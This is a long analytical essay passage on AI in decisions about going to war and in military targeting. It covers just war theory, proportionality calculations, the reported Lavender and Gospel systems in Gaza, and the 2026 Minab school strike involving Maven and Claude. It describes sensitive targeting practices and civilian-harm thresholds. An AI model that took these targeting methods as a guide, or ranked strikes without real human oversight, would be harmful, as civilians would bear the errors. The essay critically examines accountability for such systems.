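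Governments have taken some steps toward using AI to advise them on going to war. Erskine and Miller cite reports that contractors working with US special forces tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. They expect AI to be used directly in decisions about war soon, but admit that this is still speculation. War Room (2024), a US Army War College publication, described a college seminar that worked with an AI "strategic advisor". Planners could ask such a system how an adversary might react to troops near its border. An article in War on the Rocks goes much further, arguing that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the strategic level, although people will often be unable to understand its most decisive recommendations.

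### The benefits claimed

Health officials routinely compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed cases. Deeks and colleagues doubt that political and military leaders review the risks of war in similar detail. A government that fears an attack would need at least three estimates: the damage if it waits and the attack comes, the damage it will do if it strikes unnecessarily, and the damage the enemy will do in retaliation. Software could work through very many moves and replies, much as programs do in the board game Go.

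Roscini adds that AI could estimate whether measures short of force would stop an attack, and how much harm a military response would do to civilians and the environment. He also thinks AI could raise the standard of care expected of states. A state must judge on the information reasonably available to it, so a state with better tools has less excuse for a bad judgement. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, expects AI to help commanders by narrowing their options, helping them picture a situation and making up for fatigue.

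Deeks and colleagues, the lawyers who list these benefits, also see serious problems. Few internationally recognised armed attacks have occurred since 1945, and they differ so much that past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. A state may also move troops to the border as a bluff. Deeks and colleagues point out that countries reluctant to use force would train their systems on different historical examples from countries readier to use it. The software could therefore reflect a government's own attitude to war, and the government could mistake this for independent advice.

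### Renic on the prospect of success

Neil Renic, a lecturer in military ethics at the University of New South Wales, objects to these proposals on just war grounds. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026), he focuses on the two tests that seem most open to calculation, starting with whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success.

Renic grants that governments have a dismal record on this test. They have regularly overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated the cost, even when defending themselves or trying to rescue others. They have also been too pessimistic. In February 2022 Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly, and a Ukrainian leader who believed them might have given up. Revenge, fear and frustration have also led states into reckless wars. He accepts that software, which has none of these emotions,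 may help leaders reject wars they cannot win.

His first objection is that the answers will often be wrong. The data may be biased, language models produce false statements, and errors inside an opaque system are hard to find. There is also no agreed measure of success. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Somebody has to label each past war a success or a failure before a model can learn from it, and it is not obvious how to label the Korean War, which ended with each side holding roughly the territory it had at the start.

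Renic also notes that the data omit morale, will and luck, which nobody can enter in a table. The Global Firepower Ranking, for example, compares 145 armed forces by size, equipment, money and geography. A system that relied on such figures in 2022 would probably have made the same mistake about Ukraine as the experts did.

Renic's deeper objection is that AI will lead governments to ask the wrong questions. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and paid too little attention to the country's history and culture. In Libya in 2011, nobody doubted that NATO could defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and software would have correctly predicted the victory. But Libya then collapsed politically, and slave markets eventually appeared there. Renic concludes that success has to mean a just peace. What such a peace looks like, and how much it is worth sacrificing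 for, are moral and political questions.

Renic distrusts optimisation, which means finding the option that scores best on a chosen measure. Officials who concentrate on improving the score may stop asking whether they chose the right measure, and over time they lose the habit of asking. He wants them to develop a "tragic sensibility", by which he means accepting that foresight has limits, uncertainty is permanent and unrestrained ambition is dangerous. This has something in common with Augustine's view that a wise man laments even the just wars he has to fight.

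Libya supports Renic's point about questions better than his point about AI, because the NATO governments neglected the aftermath without using AI. A minister with a good system could have asked how often countries collapse after outsiders help to overthrow their rulers, and the answer might have made him hesitate. Renic predicts that AI will make such neglect worse, but he has no experiment comparing officials who use these systems with officials who do not.

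### Escalation, and what Renic concedes

The second test concerns force short of war, such as a single missile strike, a commando raid or a temporary no-fly zone. Some writers have proposed separate rules for these acts, called *jus ad vim*. One rule is that a leader should not order a limited strike that is likely to grow into a full war. Renic finds this rule useful, though he sympathises with critics who say that separate rules for small strikes permit too much violence.

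Predicting an adversary's response is an obvious use for AI, which is not subject to panic. Renic discusses a proposal by Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler to combine AI analysis with human empathy in a nuclear crisis, so that each side understands the other's fears. He replies that working with a machine changes how people act. He is especially concerned about action bias, the irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing, which makes goalkeepers dive at penalties when they could stay where they are. A leader looking at a ranked list of strikes may have the same bias, particularly if the list doesn't include waiting as an option.

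His evidence for this danger is a report that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender system. He admits that the parallel is imperfect. An officer working through many targets is in a different position from a cabinet that spends a week on one decision, so the report is weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave. Experiments with language models as advisers in simulated crises are closer to a cabinet's situation, but they mostly test the models.

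Renic does not call for a ban. He expects military rivalry and the profit motive to bring AI further into these decisions whatever its critics say, and he thinks that people and machines will work well together on some aspects of war. He makes three recommendations:

- Governments should keep some slack in the process, so that officials have time for political, legal and moral argument. He compares over-optimised decision-making to the supply chains that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic because they had nothing in reserve.
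- They should test each system to find the points at which its users can no longer reason about ethics or overrule it.
- They should give up the belief that the right algorithm will solve the dilemmas of war.

The first two would be sensible even if Renic is too pessimistic about AI, because leaders who rely only on human advisers also need time to argue.

### Last resort and good faith

International law treats last resort much as the Catechism does. According to Roscini, a state need not try peaceful measures first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. Forecasts are therefore a legitimate part of the test. A model might estimate that sanctions have a 30 per cent chance of ending a crisis, mediation 20 per cent and a direct offer 45 per cent. A leader who had dismissed direct talks would then have a reason to reconsider them.

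But the ranking cannot show that anybody tried diplomacy in good faith. A president who wants a war could send an envoy with terms that no government could accept. When the other side refuses, staff enter "talks failed" in the system, which lowers the estimated chance that further talks will succeed from 45 per cent to 10. The president can then cite the new figure as proof that he has no alternative, though he caused the failure.

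An honest government can have a milder form of the same problem. The chance that talks will succeed depends partly on what it is prepared to offer, so a forecast of 10 per cent may only mean that talks will fail on the present terms. If officials read the figure as a fact about the enemy, they will put less effort into the talks and make the forecast come true. Judging good faith requires different evidence, such as what the envoy had authority to concede, whether the deadline left time for a reply, and whether the government would have accepted a settlement that met its stated demands. Software could help by comparing the offer with terms that ended earlier disputes, but people would still have to judge whether the government meant what it offered.

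Better forecasts can also make the last resort test harder to pass, because an earlier warning gives a government more time to negotiate. Some commentators argue that if AI can identify an attack long in advance, the law should allow states to strike earlier. Roscini replies that a forecast is not a certainty, and that even if the attack were certain, the state would still have to show that only force could avert it, which is difficult when the attack is a long way off.

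### When a 0.1 per cent risk decides the answer

Proportionality seems to be the easiest test to give to a computer, since it compares harms. If a model forecasts 2,000 deaths from a war and 3,000 from inaction, war is better by 1,000 lives, counting only deaths. Suppose the war could also escalate, for instance because the enemy has a nuclear-armed ally, and escalation would kill a million more people. The expected number of deaths from the war is then 2,000 plus a million times the probability of escalation.

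| Chance of escalation | Expected deaths from war | Expected deaths from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.05% | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 3,000 |

The model's advice reverses once the chance of escalation passes 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand. Even if the model estimated the 2,000 and the 3,000 carefully, its advice still depends on whether that chance is nearer to one in 2,000 or one in 500.

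The historical record is too small to establish whether the chance of escalation is below 0.1 per cent, the figure at which the verdict changes. If a government had records of 50 similar crises, none of which escalated, the true chance could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing at the same level that the chance is below 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 similar crises without a single escalation. Experts or simulations can provide an estimate, but it will reflect their assumptions.

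This reasoning does not forbid every war near a nuclear power, even if, as a supporter of the war could object, nobody can ever exclude a one-in-a-thousand chance of escalation. A risk that small can rule out only wars with a narrow expected benefit. The critical probability is the number of lives the war is expected to save divided by the number that escalation would cost. If inaction would cost 102,000 lives instead of 3,000, the war would save 100,000, and the verdict would not change until the chance of escalation reached 10 per cent.

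Inaction can also lead to catastrophe. If it carries a 0.05 per cent chance of the same million deaths, its expected death toll rises to 3,500 and the critical probability for war rises to 0.15 per cent. So the calculation does not always favour peace, and a leader can get the answer he wants by counting the remote risks on only one side.

The just war tradition also weighs goods other than lives, such as freedom and a people's safety from later attacks. Roscini doubts that programmers can turn notions like "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. But the difficulty is already serious in this simple example, where only lives matter.

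### Prudence and explicit estimates

Aquinas gives a more detailed account of practical judgement than the just war lists do. In question 49 of the second part of the second part of *The Summa Theologica*, he names eight parts of prudence: memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness, reason, foresight, circumspection and caution. Docility means readiness to learn from others, and circumspection means attention to the circumstances of the case. The University of Notre Dame's *Treatise on Prudence* explains that the first five concern knowing what to do and the last three concern commanding it.

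Software can help most with the first group because it can search far more records than any adviser remembers. Aquinas does not demand certainty from such records. In his article on memory, he says that in practical matters people must be guided by what happens in most cases. He would not have objected to a leader asking how often sanctions work. He also thought that even learned people need advice, so a leader who refuses to look at a good forecast may be failing in docility.

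For Aquinas, foresight means directing future events towards an end, not just predicting them. A forecast that an army will take the enemy's capital in three weeks is useful to a leader with foresight, but the leader must still decide whether taking the capital would bring a just peace. Renic makes a similar complaint about Libya. Circumspection is difficult for software in another way. Aquinas observes that showing affection is normally a good way to win someone's love, but fails if the other person suspects flattery. Similarly, a peace offer that worked in most past crises may fail with a government that has just caught its opponent lying.

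Aquinas's article on caution applies to the 0.1 per cent problem. He says that people can use reason to understand common evils and take precautions against them. Rare and accidental evils are too many to foresee, but a prudent person can still prepare so that they do less harm. For a government at risk of escalation, this means spending less effort on estimating the exact probability and more on limiting the damage, by keeping a working telephone line to the enemy, choosing targets well away from the enemy's nuclear forces, and leaving the enemy a way to stop fighting without humiliation.

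The best reply to Renic is that leaders already depend on estimates and usually leave them vague. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President John F. Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who chose those words later said he meant odds of about three to one against. If he had written "25 per cent", Kennedy could have asked why anyone was recommending the plan. Opponents of a war can challenge an explicit number, and historians can later check whether the people who produced it were good forecasters.

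This reply works only if people can see how the system reached its number. Deeks and colleagues say that a bare estimate of a 90 per cent chance of attack encourages blind trust. They propose that the system list its grounds, such as satellite images of troop movements, weapons stockpiles and the other state's past behaviour, so that leaders can add what they know and notice what is missing. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army, similarly favours systems that "expose uncertainty" and encourage critical inquiry. In the proportionality example, such a system would report that its advice changes at 0.1 per cent and that it has no good way of estimating the chance.

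The proposal in War on the Rocks gives up this advantage, because people cannot challenge a recommendation they do not understand. A government that followed such a recommendation would also be unable to justify its decision to its citizens and to other states. As Deeks and colleagues write, the public will not accept the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to." After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British inquiry could examine the government's original reasons for the war. If the main reason had been the output of a system that nobody could explain, the inquiry could have established who relied on it, but not whether they had good grounds for doing so.

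## Lavender and the Gospel: AI-generated targets in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel's military used two programs to help find targets, the Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. A cabinet that receives a forecast of war has at least some time to debate it, but officers choosing targets during a war may have only seconds for each decision, and they make thousands of them. Most of what the public knows about how the two programs were used comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the military disputes the most serious parts of their accounts.

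### How the programs produced targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings from which the army believes militants operate. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said it produced 100 targets in one day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with 50 per year previously. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures are for proposed targets and do not show that attacks rose as steeply. A former intelligence officer called the result "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. A building is a military target because of how the enemy uses it, and that use can change quickly. An officer who receives a proposal therefore still has to find out how the building is being used now and who is inside.

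The fullest account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation carried out with the Hebrew news site Local Call. According to its sources, the system worked in stages:

1. Engineers gave the program data on known members of the military wings of Hamas, which governed Gaza, and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.
2. The program learned which features these people shared. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples for a system of this kind: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.
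3. It searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same features and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.
5. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes.

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist in Berlin, identified the technique as positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with the news site netzpolitik.org. Such a program learns from examples of confirmed militants and from many people whose status is unknown. Because it has no list of confirmed civilians, its designers cannot directly count how many civilians it marks by mistake, so they have to estimate the number or ask people to check the results.

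### Where the four main figures come from

Six officers who had served in the war spoke to +972 Magazine, and four of them said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said this was a peak. The total rose and fell with the threshold for marking someone, and when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began marking police and civil defence workers. The number of marked people the army attacked is unknown.

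The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from B., who was describing his own routine. He used the time to check that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the armed wings had no women and that a woman on the list was therefore a mistake. Other sources agreed that, for junior militants, the army required no other check before it approved bombing a house.

The error rate of 10 per cent comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Staff examined a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. A sample of that size is large enough to fix the rate within a few percentage points, so chance matters less than what the staff counted as correct. One source said the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If the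 staff used an equally loose definition of Hamas affiliation, they would have counted such workers as correct.

One source put the limit on civilian deaths for a junior militant at 15, and another put it at 20. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. The officers also disagree about how long these practices lasted. One said that the army bombed junior militants at home only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, while another remembered the high limit lasting for most of his service. The army gave general approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, so the highest limit and the automatic use of the lists may have overlapped only briefly.

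### The military's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told *The Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom officers may attack. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Tara John of CNN reported that the IDF did not dispute that the tool exists.

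The IDF's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said earlier. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. In November 2023 the military also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets", according to a magazine article in the AI Incident Database. The lecturer stressed that people make the final decisions, so the IDF may mean only that no program makes them.

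The IDF's denial about procedure is harder to test. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what their superiors allowed them to skip, so both accounts could be true. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but added that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems.

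### What later reporting confirmed

The civilian limit now has the best support of the four figures. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, immediately after the Hamas attack, the military had let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped choose or vet targets. Country News adds that the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but said its methods remained lawful. The order covered a wide range of targets, so it would have applied even without Lavender.

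Work published in 2026 has added testimony and legal argument, but nobody outside the military has audited the 10 per cent error rate. In June, Rehak and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock argued in a paper that using software such as Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. In September the documentary *Naza*, in which soldiers describe the army's methods, won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival. One of its two directors, Yuval Abraham, also reported the 2024 investigation, so the film is not fully independent of it.

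### Is a score evidence that a man is a combatant?

The IDF holds that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. Most just war writers would accept this for Hamas's military wing, since a soldier remains a legitimate target even when asleep in barracks. The difficulty is proving that a particular man is a member.

A high score is evidence that a man resembles known members, which may justify an analyst in looking at him more closely. But many of the features that raise a score have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when people who flee bombing change address and lose phones or lend them to relatives. Sources told +972 that Lavender wrongly marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. thought most of its mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son,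 a brother or someone else.

A defender could reply that all such evidence is uncertain, since a uniform shows only that its wearer is probably a soldier, and a human analyst also infers membership from calls and contacts. This is true, and the just war tradition requires moral certainty, which is less than proof. But an army issues uniforms so that others can recognise its members. Changing phones does not serve that purpose, so as evidence it needs support from something the man has done or a role he holds. The officers could have looked for that support in the intelligence files, but the army did not require them to.

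The 10 per cent figure also understates the risk of error in the doubtful cases. It is an average over the whole list, and people just above the threshold are likely to be misidentified more often than people near the top. Suppose a list of 1,000 names has 45 errors among the top 900 and 55 among the last 100. The overall error rate is 10 per cent, but an officer who attacks someone from the last 100 is more likely than not to kill a civilian. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, which would have brought in more of these cases.

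Vitoria's rule against killing anyone for a future fault bears directly on this, because he applied it to grown men as well as children. He presumes men who are not soldiers but could later take up arms are innocent unless there is evidence against them. He admits that someone might defend killing them as a precaution, but he rejects that argument, partly because a victor can take them prisoner or exile them instead.

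Vitoria's rule does not protect a man who already serves in a rocket crew, so he would have no objection on this ground if Lavender had marked only such men. The rule applies when a score measures how dangerous a person may become, or when it treats friendship with militants as a step towards joining them. The one required check, confirming that a target was male, showed only that he belonged to the group from which Hamas recruits, and Vitoria refused to let soldiers kill men for that reason.

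One of +972's sources defended the practice by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target, so an army must accept a margin of error. This would make the wrongly marked men like bystanders, whose deaths a commander foresees but does not want, but double effect does not cover a man whom the officer means to kill. The remaining excuse is ignorance, which is weak here because the officers knew that about one in ten of the marked men was innocent and that their check could not identify which ones.

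Senior commanders bear more of this responsibility than the officers at the screens, because they approved the lists and demanded more targets. But lower-ranking officers also had a surprising amount of authority. One officer told +972 that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later considered this a serious decision, and said such decisions were not made at high levels.

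### A fixed limit on civilian deaths

The reported figures allow an estimate of how many civilians this policy kills for each militant. If 100 strikes each kill one target and 15 bystanders, and 10 per cent of the targets are misidentified, the strikes kill 90 militants, 10 men wrongly taken for militants and 1,500 bystanders. That is 1,510 civilians, or about 16.8 for each militant. In general, if *b* is the number of bystanders killed per strike and *e* is the share of targets who are civilians, the number of civilians killed per militant is (*b* + *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*).

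| Bystanders killed per strike | No targets wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 15 | 15 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 22.3 | 29.0 |

The limit per strike affects civilian deaths far more than the software's accuracy does. Perfect identification would lower the number of civilians killed per militant from 16.8 to 15, while reducing the limit to five would lower it to 5.7. People chose the limit and could have chosen the same one without AI, yet public debate has concentrated on the algorithm.

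These figures are upper limits, because a strike could kill fewer people than allowed. Fifteen bystander deaths for each of 37,000 targets would come to 555,000, while Gaza's health ministry had counted just over 72,000 deaths from all causes in the war by February 2026. The military announced that it had hit 15,000 targets by the war's 35th day, and the ministry counted some 15,000 dead by 24 November 2023. That is about one death per target, though many targets were probably empty buildings or tunnels. Even with that average, many attacks could have been very deadly. Airwars, a London monitoring group, says in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that it documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

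The calculation is too low in one respect, since it assumes that the target is at home. +972 reported that strikes sometimes hit homes when the target was elsewhere, because nobody had checked in real time. If he is absent in one strike out of five and the bystanders still die, the figure rises from 16.8 to about 20.9 civilians per militant.

A preset limit on expected civilian deaths helps officers treat similar cases alike and restrains a junior officer who is angry or frightened. The United States has used such limits too. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped lead the campaign against Islamic State, said that the limit for a low-level commander was usually zero, and that he himself needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Used this way, the limit determines who must judge whether a strike is proportionate, and a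 strike below the limit may still be disproportionate.

As +972's sources describe it, the Gaza limit on permitted harm replaced the judgement of whether a strike's military gain justified that harm. They said the limit applied to all suspected junior militants, without anyone weighing what killing a particular man would achieve. It fell from 15 to five and then rose again within weeks, and it is hard to believe that the military value of a junior militant changed so much in that time. If the IDF is right that commanders weighed each strike individually, this criticism fails, but then several of its own officers misunderstood the rules they were working under.

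The harm estimates were unreliable as well. B. said that in the first week officers did not really count the people in each house because they could not tell who was at home. +972 also found that the software later used to estimate the number of civilians in a household was inaccurate. Even a sensible limit on civilian deaths gives little protection if nobody knows how many people are inside.

Vitoria allowed an army to fire cannon at a fortress knowing that innocent people inside would die, if it could not fight a just war otherwise. But he thought it wrong to kill many innocent people to reach a few guilty ones if taking the fortress would have little effect on the outcome of the war. One Israeli officer called the junior militants "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. If that description is accurate, killing 15 civilians to kill one of them clearly fails Vitoria's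 test.

Three sources said that the IDF used only unguided bombs on junior militants, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. The least valuable targets therefore received the bombs most likely to kill everyone in the house. The IDF replied that its aircraft calculate a release point that makes unguided bombs precise, but an accurately dropped bomb that brings down a house still kills the family inside. The IDF also said that most of its munitions were guided, which is compatible with a US intelligence estimate that about 45 per cent were unguided.

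The IDF also blames Hamas for fighting from homes, schools and hospitals. The Christian ethicist Paul Ramsey made part of this argument about Vietnam. He held that guerrillas who fight from among villagers enlarge the area their enemy may attack and share the guilt for the deaths that follow. +972's sources agreed that Hamas hides among civilians, but said that the men on these lists were often at home, with no military activity there. The army bombed them there because homes were easier to find. Ramsey's argument does not cover that reason, and the rule of necessity requires an officer to ask whether he could attack the same man elsewhere with fewer people nearby.

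### The case that AI can make attacks more discriminating

Human targeting has also killed many people by mistake. John Thorne (2020), a US Air Force officer, argues for AI in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a student paper for the Naval War College, and discusses two such mistakes. In 2015, an American aircraft crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after confusing it with another walled compound. In 2020, an Iranian operator mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile. Both the crew and the operator acted quickly under the stress of a threat that did not exist. Thorne thinks software, which does not feel that stress, could have warned them.

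Thorne's main argument is that a soldier has a duty to avoid harm he can foresee, so a tool that helps him foresee more harm also allows him to avoid more. In 2015, for example, an air strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Iraq reportedly caused 70 civilian casualties because explosives stored there also blew up. Better models of buildings and their contents might have predicted this. Thorne proposes a system that would compare hundreds of ways to attack the same target and rank them by chance of success and expected civilian deaths.

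Thorne gives a good example of why such comparisons matter. In June 2019 Donald Trump called off a strike on Iran after hearing that it would kill 150 people. According to press reports, that figure was the worst case for a daytime attack, but the strike was planned for night, when fewer people would be there. Thorne then suggests that 150 deaths might have seemed proportionate beside the 7,000 civilians whom Russian air strikes had reportedly killed in Syria. That is a poor argument, because somebody else's worse conduct is irrelevant to whether a strike is proportionate.

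B. offered a different defence of Lavender, saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument matters for the test of right intention because a program feels no grief. But other officers told +972 that the desire for revenge had influenced the policy itself. People in that mood still set the threshold and the limit, so the program could apply a vengeful policy. B. also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the killing easier.

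Other defenders point to the lack of time. Lebanon24 summarises an opinion piece in which Amy Neustein argues that Israel had to work quickly because Hamas held more than 240 hostages and foreign governments were pressing for a short war. She thinks relying only on human checks might have pushed the army towards cruder methods. The pressure was real, but it is a better argument for using AI to sort the data than for a 20-second review. At one hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have checked all 37,000 people in 37 days. They could have finished sooner by checking only the people the army intended to attack.

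### When that case would hold

Chapa said that people should make the judgments about both disguised fishing boats and civilian infrastructure, so his case for AI gives little support to its use in Gaza. He also worries about placing young officers where they may cultivate vice instead of virtue. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and such a job would give an officer little practice in prudence.

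Thorne wants a person to approve every attack, but the use of Lavender formally met that condition. The person also needs the time, the information and the freedom to refuse. The check must also be able to catch the errors the system makes. Listening for a male voice can reveal that a target is a woman, but not that a man has borrowed his brother's phone. An officer would have to establish who is using the phone now and find some evidence of that person's role.

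The army would also have to measure the system's accuracy in the conditions where it is used. When American analysts corrected a target-recognition program in the Middle East in 2017, its accuracy rose from 60 to 80 per cent. Jack Shanahan, the general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, explained that a new place might have more scrub or fewer buildings than the training videos showed. Conditions in Gaza also changed as people fled, so a sample from the second week of the war was poor evidence of the system's accuracy in later months. Thorne found a similar weakness in American estimates of civilian harm, which relied on population data that suppliers updated once a year and that reflected peacetime habits.

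Greater accuracy would still not be enough if the army used the time it saved to attack more people. Suppose analysts working alone make 100 strikes and get 20 per cent of the targets wrong, so they attack 20 innocent people. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, that number rises to 100. B. said officers "were constantly being pressured" to find more targets. For AI to reduce the total harm, commanders would have to accept days with few targets and use the time saved to check names and look for a less harmful time, place or weapon.

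Finally, the army would need to investigate its mistakes honestly. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* summarises a later +972 investigation, which found that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of attacks. TRT is Turkey's state broadcaster and its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, so its summary needs caution. The article also relays a claim that the military recorded everyone it killed from the program's lists as a terrorist. If that is true, the military's records would show an error rate of zero, however many of the dead were civilians.

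## The strike on the Minab school: verification and responsibility

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Americans had the wrong description of the building, and a careful look at a satellite photograph could have corrected it. This problem differed from the one critics raised in Gaza, where they asked whether a score could show that a man was a fighter.

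### How a school stayed on the target list

Most public knowledge of the American side comes from officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Their account appears in Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so nobody outside can compare the two. With details from other reporting, the sequence runs as follows:

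1. The building used to stand inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and American intelligence recorded it as a military facility.
2. A wall between the building and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). By 2018 satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.
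3. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that had no connection to the main database for choosing targets.
4. In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. According to The New Indian Express, planners had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.
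5. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the site into a program called the Maven Smart System, still labelled as an IRGC facility. It emerged among the recommended targets for the first day.
6. The site then went through further human review, and confidence in its military label stayed high throughout.
7. No civilian-harm specialist looked at it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that do this work, Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and officials had decided not to involve the team in planning.

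The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. It also cites a *New York Times* report that their imagery was seven years old. The images would then date from about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared. If both reports are right, even the outdated images may have shown signs of a school.

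Investigators from a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" of the American missiles, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first missile struck the lower floor, and the second soon struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight detonation points across the compound, and at five of them the damage suggested that a weapon had come through a roof. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit 12 other structures in the base. This pattern points to a planned attack on a list of buildings that included the school.

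Reported death tolls differ. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An earlier UN letter cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. A November report on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, which draws on *The Atlantic*, puts the toll at more than 170.

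### What Maven does, and what Claude did

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone video. Palantir Technologies makes the present system, which combines over 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, on one screen. It classifies targets, recommends weapons for them and assembles plans for strikes. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts and that Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

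Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of the system. Military Times reported in March that Maven used it to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. Reports disagree about the scale. Military Times says the software as a whole produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, while The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report shows that Claude ranked the Minab site or wrote anything about it.

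No published evidence establishes that AI chose the school. Human analysts had labeled the building as military years before, and people put it into Maven. The software apparently moved it from a long list of candidates to a shorter list of first-day targets. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

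Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. There is some support for their view in an earlier strike, which shows that an old record and a series of failed checks can kill civilians without any AI. In May 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still had the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target, but his warnings did not stop the raid.

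Maven may still have made the mistake less likely to be caught. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it is unclear why. People who believe a program has already checked for old data have less reason to check for it themselves. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the intelligence or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Both accounts may be accurate, since the software could have worked as designed while officers relied on it for a check it did not perform.

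### The UN findings and the American response

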